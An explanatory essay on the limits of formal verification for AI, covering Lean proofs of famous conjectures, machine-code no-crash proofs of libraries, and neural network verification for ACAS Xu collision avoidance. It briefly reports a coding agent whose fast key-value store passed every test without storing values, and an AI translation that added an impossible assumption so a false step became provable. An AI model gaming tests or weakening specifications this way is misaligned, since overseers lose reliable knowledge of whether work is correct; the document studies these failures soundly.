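# What formal verification can and cannot guarantee for AI systems outside mathematics

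## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with a computer checking every step, to show that a system or one of its outputs meets a precisely written requirement. For decades people wrote these proofs by hand, and the labour mostly confined the method to famous theorems and small, critical pieces of software, such as compilers and the cores of operating systems. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at some 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had generated in 11 days. As proofs become easier to produce, they might also be used to check what AI systems do in medicine, law, insurance or transport. How far they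 can do so depends on what a proof establishes and what it assumes.

### The parts of a proof

Before anyone can prove that a program correctly returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, someone has to write down precisely what "correct" means. This written requirement is called the specification, and the proof shows that the program meets it. Here the specification might be that, for every a and b, the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it a program that returns the larger number plus one would meet the specification.

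A proof also assumes a model, which is a mathematical description of the machine, environment or people involved. It is usually called a "world model" where "model" could also mean an AI model. A simple model of a computer might let numbers grow without limit, while a real chip gives each number a fixed amount of space. This difference matters for a program that adds a and b, because the sum may not fit, but not for one that only compares them.

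The proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a rule of logic. If a is at least b, the program returns a, which meets all three clauses. If a is smaller than b, the program returns b, and the same reasoning applies. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many pairs.

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. In Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians, this program is called the kernel. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether a professor, an AI or a fraud wrote it. But a proof means what people take it to mean only if certain things that it does not establish are also right. These things, called the trusted base, include the specification, the model, the checker, and the compiler and hardware that run the checker.

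A proof can be about a system, in which case it holds for every input the system could receive. It can also be about a single output, regardless of the system that produced it. If an AI drafts a railway timetable, for example, a short program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same platform at once, and nobody needs to understand how the AI produced the timetable. That check applies only to the timetable it was run on, so tomorrow's would have to be checked separately.

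Checking an output by proof also gives a stronger guarantee than searching it for mistakes. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had AI models search one another's mathematical answers for specific errors that a judge could confirm. A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed error may still contain one that the models lacked the time or skill to find.

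### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. This function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in full, but nobody had to because Lean checks each step by machine.

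The statement is the part a reader has to inspect. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the one-line statement in full. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Even a one-line formal statement needs care. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its library has to assign one. If that value were 0, a statement without the clause s ≠ 1 would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. The clause excludes that point, so the assigned value doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

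The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the result a day after its release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains why. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Someone then wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

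Sutherland, at MIT, also listed the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. This matters because anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom. Alpöge's proof uses the three standard Lean axioms, including the axiom of choice. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and got the same outcome (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

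Readers could be certain of the result well before they understood the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright, relying on the Lean files for the rest. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the original ones, so anyone who had read those five days earlier did not need to read them again.

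All this assumes that the checkers work. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check on one kind of definition, an omission that let a person prove any false statement. A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

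A newer checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. That proof does not cover the compiler or the other software con-leche relies on, as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, so there is a second version in another programming language. Claude wrote con-leche too, under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof about it. Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The Collatz file shows that two checkers can fail on the same proof. But for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be wrong, a whole set of separately written checkers would have to fail together, which leaves about as little doubt as mathematics ever does.

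In other cases, the statement is the weaker point. Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot that error, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result (OpenAI never claimed that it did).

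### A refund for a serious delay

Outside mathematics, the statement to be proved is seldom one line, and many things besides the statement can go wrong. Suppose an airline wants a program to apply the rule "refund the passenger if the delay was serious." Nobody can prove anything about a word as vague as "serious", so the airline needs a formalization, a translation from ordinary language into logic or code. It decides to pay if and only if the plane lands at least 180 minutes after its scheduled time. The program subtracts the scheduled time from the landing time and compares the result with 180. It is easy to prove that the program does this correctly for every pair of times. Passengers can still get the wrong answer, for any of four reasons.

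The written rule may not match what the airline's managers intended. For example, a passenger might land 50 minutes late, miss the last connection of the day and get home the next morning. The managers would have wanted to pay, but they wrote the rule with single flights in mind, so the program denies payment, as the rule specifies.

The world model may be wrong. The proof assumed that a plane lands at the airport printed on the ticket. If fog diverts a flight to an airport 200 kilometres away and it lands ten minutes behind schedule, the program computes a delay of ten minutes, even though the passengers haven't reached their destination.

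The input facts may be false. If a clerk types 14:10 instead of 17:10 as the arrival time, the proof still applies, because it covers every pair of times the program could receive. The program's refusal then follows correctly from a false arrival time.

People may also disagree about the right standard. Even when everyone has the correct times, the airline's definition of a "serious" delay as 180 minutes may not match that of a passenger who missed a funeral by an hour. Better drafting cannot resolve this disagreement, because the two sides have no shared intention for the text to capture. Someone with authority has to choose a threshold, and others may contest the choice.

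*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem in software engineering, but with two gaps, one between the written requirements and what people want, and one between the model and the world. It treats assumptions about inputs as part of the model, and conflicts over what to build as part of the requirements. For decisions about people, it seems better to keep all four separate because the remedies differ. A mistyped time can be fixed by correcting one record. A model that omits diversions misjudges every diverted flight until someone redesigns it. A dispute over what "serious" means goes to a regulator or a court.

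In the main example from Krentsel and colleagues, an AI falls into such a gap without breaking any rule. A coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Its version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them on demand. The written requirements did not include storing the values. They argue that a proof would not necessarily have caught this, since a proof covers only the requirements as written and the situations that the model allows.

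Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes whether a system or output meets its specification. Validation establishes whether the specification and the model fit people's needs and the real world, which no proof can do. The distinction also applies in mathematics. Lean's manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, validation meant reading one line and the definitions behind it, but for the refund it means talking to passengers, watching what happens on foggy days and auditing the clerks.

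### Why most systems have no complete specification

One response is to write the specification more carefully and include missed connections and diversions. This works for a few kinds of software. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, names compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and the small cores of operating systems. Each has a clear boundary and a purpose that its users agree on. Once such a specification exists, the essay argues, the proof is "merely expensive".

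A web browser is different because nobody can say exactly what it is supposed to do. Even for the PDF format, which has an official standard, the company Galois spent several years trying to write a formal specification, and the result described neither what existing PDF readers do nor what they should do. People tend to blame the reader when a file fails to open, so every reader silently repairs faulty files in its own way. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. When Galois staff tried to write specifications with clients and asked whether the system should allow a particular behavior, the clients usually said they had never thought about it.

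This is one firm's experience, and the firm calls its diagnosis a hypothesis. But the refund office looks much more like the browser than the compiler, because it has to handle strikes, volcanic ash, passengers who change their names and situations no one has foreseen.

A partial specification can still be worth proving. The airline could prove that no passenger ever receives the same refund twice, without defining "serious". Proofs that a software library never makes a memory error also use partial specifications. The proposed proofs that an AI system is safe relative to a model of the world would need a far more complete description of what could go wrong.

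### Theorems about what nobody can prove

Some writers instead place the obstacle in mathematics itself. The classic result is Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever issue a wrong refund. Take an arbitrary program Q and build a new one that runs Q, discards its output, and then issues a wrong refund. The new program issues a wrong refund exactly when Q stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether Q stops, which Alan Turing had already shown no program can determine in general.

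Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for every possible program. Airlines do not need one, because their programmers can choose a design that is easy to prove things about, such as one subtraction and one comparison, and reject designs that are hard to verify. The compiler for the programming language Rust takes the same approach. It rejects some harmless programs, but the ones it accepts make no memory errors if they stay within the language's safe part. Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size, because the network computes each answer in a fixed number of steps. Verifying such a network is difficult because there are so many cases that covering them takes a lot of computation.

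Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures each output by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper argues that for any fixed proof system, there is a level n such that the system cannot prove of any particular output x that "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first proof of such a statement and print x. That program would be shorter than n, contradicting the proof that x has complexity above n.

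Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant outputs of high complexity, but that does not follow. As Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, the system cannot prove that such an output is highly complex, but its compliance may still be trivial to prove. For example, if the policy requires an output to have an even number of digits, outputs of any complexity can satisfy it, and a verifier can certify each one by counting its digits. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a separate proof to every output, requires that complex outputs can be certified as compliant.

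Another impossibility result is closer to the real difficulty, because it concerns the step from ordinary language to logic. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, so that a translation into Lean keeps the meaning, is harder in general than Turing's halting problem. They also give examples of faulty AI translations, including OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not follow the argument in the written paper. A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem still proves that theorem, whether or not the paper's argument is sound. Their result, like Rice's, also concerns a general method, one that would work for every text. An ambiguity in a single text can usually be resolved more easily by asking whoever wrote it. In the refund case, that means asking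 the airline what it meant by "serious", though it may never have decided.

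## Proofs that software libraries cannot crash

Almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, even though few people can say exactly what a given piece of software should do. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used not crashing as a partial specification for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read images or unpack compressed files. Claude wrote proofs that 239 test programs built from these libraries never crash, under certain conditions. Such proofs used to take "years of expert effort", according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new ones took a few weeks.

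### From random inputs to every input

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs and watching for crashes. For each library, someone writes short test programs, called entry points, that take a string of bytes from the fuzzer and pass it to the library's code.

Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ ten-byte strings, and a computer that tried a million every second would need some 38 billion years to try them all. Good fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss a bug that only one exact combination of bytes triggers.

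Anthropic kept the test programs but proved a stronger claim about them. One run of a fuzzer shows that a test program exits normally on one input. The theorem is that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MiB (about 67 million bytes). "Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A memory error is an attempt to read or write outside the memory that the program may use. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if some condition is false. Because the tests already existed, Anthropic did not have to work out a new specification for each library.

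There are too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a proof is built from facts about the program's loops. Suppose a loop copies n bytes, one at a time, into a space with room for n. The proof uses a fact that is true before the first copy and stays true after each one, in this case that the loop has copied at most n bytes so far. Since the loop stops when it reaches n, every write lands inside the space for any n. Real libraries have many loops that work on much more complicated data, and finding the right fact for each one used to take experts a long time.

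If a bug can make the program crash, the theorem is false and any attempt to prove it fails, often close to the faulty code. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and drafted fixes for them, according to a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One of them, in the XML library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to write past the end of their allocated memory. The proofs also caught bugs that Anthropic had planted and testing had missed.

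### Why the proofs are about machine code

Most of these libraries are written in C, which a compiler translates into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Anthropic's theorems are about the machine code. A proof about the C code would have left the compiler in the trusted base, and compilers have bugs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a second reason for proving theorems about machine code. A processor's instructions probably have simpler rules than a programming language does, and one description of the processor works for programs written in any language.

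The drawback of these proofs is their length. One program with 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or some 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports 180 million lines in total. The kernel of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, checked all of them.

### The conditions of the guarantee

The theorems hold only under these conditions:

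- The program calls the library in the way that one of the 239 test programs does. The proofs say nothing about functions that those tests never reach.
- The input is smaller than 64 MiB.
- The processor uses the RISC-V instruction set, behaves as the model describes and never malfunctions.
- The program runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, with no others sharing its memory.
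- The program is statically linked, so it contains all the library code it needs and does not load shared copies when it starts.
- Linux responds to the program's requests as the model describes.
- The program has a fixed memory budget.

Anthropic points out that most people run these libraries differently, on x86 or ARM processors, with dynamic linking and a different C standard library, glibc. The same C code compiled for a laptop produces different machine code, which the theorem does not cover, though a bug fixed in the C code is usually fixed everywhere. Some of the proofs also apply only to versions that Claude had patched, so the unpatched versions have no guarantee even on RISC-V.

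Such proofs are possible for ordinary computers, but harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V setting, while the optimized version that glibc chose for the team's processor takes 316. The proof assumes the exact processor of the team's test machine and no outside interference with the program. It also does not rule out a crash in glibc's start-up code, before the main part of the program begins.

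### Wrong answers without a crash

A calendar library can satisfy the theorem and still give Tuesday for a date that falls on a Wednesday. So can a login library that accepts an expired password. Security researchers call these errors logic bugs, because the software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A tool can recognize a crash in any program, but it needs to know what the program is for to recognize a wrong weekday.

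Assertions close part of this gap. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem also guarantees that no file under the size limit comes back changed. A proof can cover much more where a published standard exists. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's official description.

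Many programs have no such document. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, explain that the popular programming language Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever a program called CPython does. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The team ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results matched for 99.95% of them. OpenNET describes the rest as known edge cases. No proof could have replaced this comparison, because it was a form of validation.

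### How much cheaper proofs have become

The usual benchmark for the effort of verification is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) first proved correct in 2009. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day per line of C. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Kleppmann argued that with proofs this laborious, most companies were better off living with their bugs, but that AI would soon change that.

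Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the change, though, because the seL4 team proved something much stronger. They proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, which rules out wrong answers as well as crashes. Someone also had to write that specification, while Anthropic could start from existing tests.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, is a better comparison because it also proves much more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports AI-written proofs about the machine code of Signal's own software library. They include a proof of forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that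 people have to trust. That is still a lot to review, but cryptographers at least have precise definitions of what "secure" should mean.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified programs have had bugs, mostly in places the proofs did not cover. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers coordinate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most of the bugs were in the unverified code connecting the proved parts to the network, the disk and the operating system, about which the proofs had made false assumptions. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the protocols, the rules for coordinating the computers, which were the main subject of the proofs.

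A 2026 case followed the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct, as *Who Watches the Watchers* recounts. Its author then used Claude to help test the program over 105 million runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the tests found no memory errors in the program's own code but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

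Proofs about machine code cover more of this connecting code. In Anthropic's project, the parts of the C library that a program uses are compiled into it, so the proof has to cover them too. The proofs don't cover Linux or the processor, which is why Keles still considers the trusted base "huge". But all 239 theorems can share one model of Linux and RISC-V, so correcting or carefully reviewing that model would benefit every theorem, though a mistake in it could also undermine every one.

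### The specification as the bottleneck

Now that proofs are so much easier to produce, the hardest part is often deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification. They discuss Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He had an AI model translate some of Anthropic's software into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about an AI's translation of a program is not automatically a proof about the program.

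Some translations of code into formal models are badly wrong. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and it produced essentially the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such translations scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled program itself.

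A specification can also be wrong in ways that make the proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which researchers gave AI systems deliberately false steps to translate. One was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a theorem. Rewarding an AI for completing proofs gives it an incentive to change statements in this way.

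Keles would like people to say which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified software". In his view, the label worked for seL4 and CompCert because proofs took so much effort that nobody expected experts to waste it on trivial properties. Other researchers also reviewed the work, built on it and found bugs in it. AI has removed the first safeguard by reducing the effort, and it produces proofs too fast for researchers to check them in the same way. Keles also expects specifications to be vaguer for software that is closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists.

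This revives an argument that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made in 1979. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. It argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this with them, and that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing. The paper has annoyed people ever since. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) reports that the charge of polemical overreach came up when a Harvard colleague was choosing papers for a book of computer science classics.

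They were wrong about the need for human readers, at least for the proof itself. Software checks proofs better than people do, which is why Lean's community could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release. Constant change is also less of an obstacle if an AI can redo a proof in days. Their point about specifications has held up much better, since a checker cannot determine whether 26,000 lines of definitions describe what Signal's users need. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) had already proposed using formal proof to support the usual collaboration among people. In practice, people would argue over the definitions and leave the proofs to the checker.

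### Proofs about the code around an AI

An AI can use these methods to prove that a program it has written meets a specification, and engineers can use them to prove things about the ordinary software that surrounds an AI model. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a June 2026 report by the research organization RAND on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Another RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes formally verified protocols for moving data between the separate parts of a data centre, to stop even the most capable governments from stealing or altering a model.

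Proofs about software libraries don't cover what an AI model tells people. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to suggest drug doses. Its engineers could prove that the surrounding software never shows one patient's records to another and never passes on a dose above 100 milligrams. If the chatbot then suggests 50 milligrams for a patient who should get 5, the software passes the suggestion on, and the proof still holds because the dose is under the limit.

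## A neural network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions

Proofs about an AI model are harder than proofs about the software around it, because nobody writes a neural network line by line. Training sets its internal numbers, called parameters, and there can be billions of them. Proofs are still possible for small networks, and the best-known ones concern a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft.

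ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose pilots usually sit on the ground. Its designers worked out the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. An early prototype made of 45 small networks takes up less than 3 megabytes.

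Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose their safe vertical separation. That network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system then issues the advice with the lowest score.

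Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give a wrong answer in a situation that falls between the tested ones.

### Ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked properties of neural networks with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. They gave it a network's equations and the opposite of the property they hoped to prove. If no input satisfies all of these formulas, the property holds, and any input that does satisfy them is a counterexample.

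One of their ten properties is that when the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As a formula, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)).

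Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the team tested, in just under eight hours. Some of the other properties applied to dozens of networks and some to only one, bringing the total to 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five.

Almost all the counterexamples violated one property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team concluded that the networks were fine, because they are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may score "clear of conflict" badly even when the danger is distant. Another counterexample exposed a real mistake, where a network's output differed from the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network. The solver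 could only show that a network violated a property, so people had to decide which of the two to change.

### How the proofs work

The networks consist mostly of simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up weighted values from the previous layer and a constant, then passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and an output y:

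h1 = max(0, 2x − 1)
h2 = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.1. The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Since h1 lies between 0 and 1, and h2 between 0 and 0.5, y lies between 0 − 2·0.5 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The upper bound of 1 is correct but too loose to prove this, because it combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and no single x produces both.

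Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 works better. Up to that point both units are off, so y = 0. Above it both are on, and y = (2x − 1) − 2(x − 0.5) = 0. The output is therefore 0 for every x, which proves the property.

Every ReLU can be on or off, so each additional one can double the number of cases to check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

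But most of the combinations never occur. In the small example, both units switch at the same x, so two of the four combinations are impossible. Reluplex keeps narrowing the range of values that each ReLU can receive. Once the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, that ReLU needs no split. The team often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. When Reluplex hits a contradiction, it identifies the earlier split that caused it and can abandon several splits at once. Even so, checking one property across 41 networks took 1.5 million splits and more than four days of computing.

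Newer verifiers compute tighter bounds before they split. They bound a unit by two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, h1 is never above x and never below x − 0.5, and the same is true of 2·h2. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least −0.5. Because the x cancels out, this range is half as wide as the first, without any split. A program called α,β-CROWN computes such lines on graphics chips, adjusts their slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible and splits only where the bounds are still too loose.

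α,β-CROWN won the latest round of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled every ACAS Xu problem, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. There are 186 of these because the organizers test the first four properties on all 45 networks, and they include the five that had defeated Reluplex. The programs proved 139 and refuted 47. Second place overall went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Claude Code.

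"Proved" means a little less here than in Lean. The competition does not yet require verifiers to output a proof that a separate checker could confirm, although the organizers want to require this eventually. Anyone relying on a result therefore has to trust the verifier, and verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect.

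### From proved properties to safe flight

The property about the oncoming intruder does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision. In the formula, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second if they are at the same height. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second, so even an aircraft that started turning immediately would have moved only about 22 feet sideways by then. The proof rules out an absurd answer from the network, but Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether either aircraft gets out of the way.

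The proof does not cover errors in the measurements the network receives. If a faulty radar reports an intruder at 6,000 feet when it is at 1,600, the formula no longer applies. For small errors, a proof of robustness helps by showing that the advice stays the same if each input shifts by at most some amount δ. Katz and colleagues tried this for five situations on one network. In one, the advice could not change at δ = 0.025 but could at δ = 0.05. They also proved a similar property for all situations at once, which requires reasoning about two copies of the network side by side, but only for small networks.

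Pilots may also ignore the advice. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, told one crew over Überlingen in 2002 to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew followed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending. They collided, and all 71 people on both aircraft died. Engineers can assume in a proof that pilots respond within a certain time, but they cannot prove that pilots will.

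Each piece of advice changes where the aircraft go, which changes the network's next inputs. Proving that a whole encounter is free of collisions therefore means following this loop from beginning to end, using a world model of how aircraft move. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had also worked on Reluplex, used this approach to prove that networks inspired by the ACAS X family were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. They found that looser limits could lead to unsafe encounters. Their method can also allow for pilot delay and sensor error, given a range for each.

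In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found encounters in which the 45 ACAS Xu networks fail to prevent a collision, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal turns and an intruder that only flies straight. Reluplex had proved most of its properties about these same networks five years earlier. Those properties were true, but they did not guarantee that the aircraft would avoid a collision.

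People have proved properties of the whole loop for simpler machines. One technique is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step until the machine settles. VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 problems of this kind about a drone controller, and two programs settled them all, proving 68 and refuting 12. The problems used a small neural network to model the drone's physics, so the results hold for a real drone only as far as that network describes its motion correctly.

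### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Different chips add in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

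The solver, Reluplex, also uses rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. The team measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They say this adds confidence but does not guarantee that the results are correct. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched systematically for inputs that exploit rounding, and found some that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness.

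The competition has run into the same problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organizers therefore evaluated all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not overrule another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the answer in a borderline case depends on the machine.

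For ACAS Xu, rounding matters only when two scores are almost equal. An engineer could address this by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that "clear of conflict" scores worse than some turn by at least a given margin, and then showing that rounding errors are smaller than that margin. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### What aviation regulators ask for

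For conventional flight software, regulators expect developers to trace every part of the code to a written requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. The European regulator, EASA, has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and document and test both the training process and the finished network. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, a category that roughly fits a system that advises a pilot. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI.

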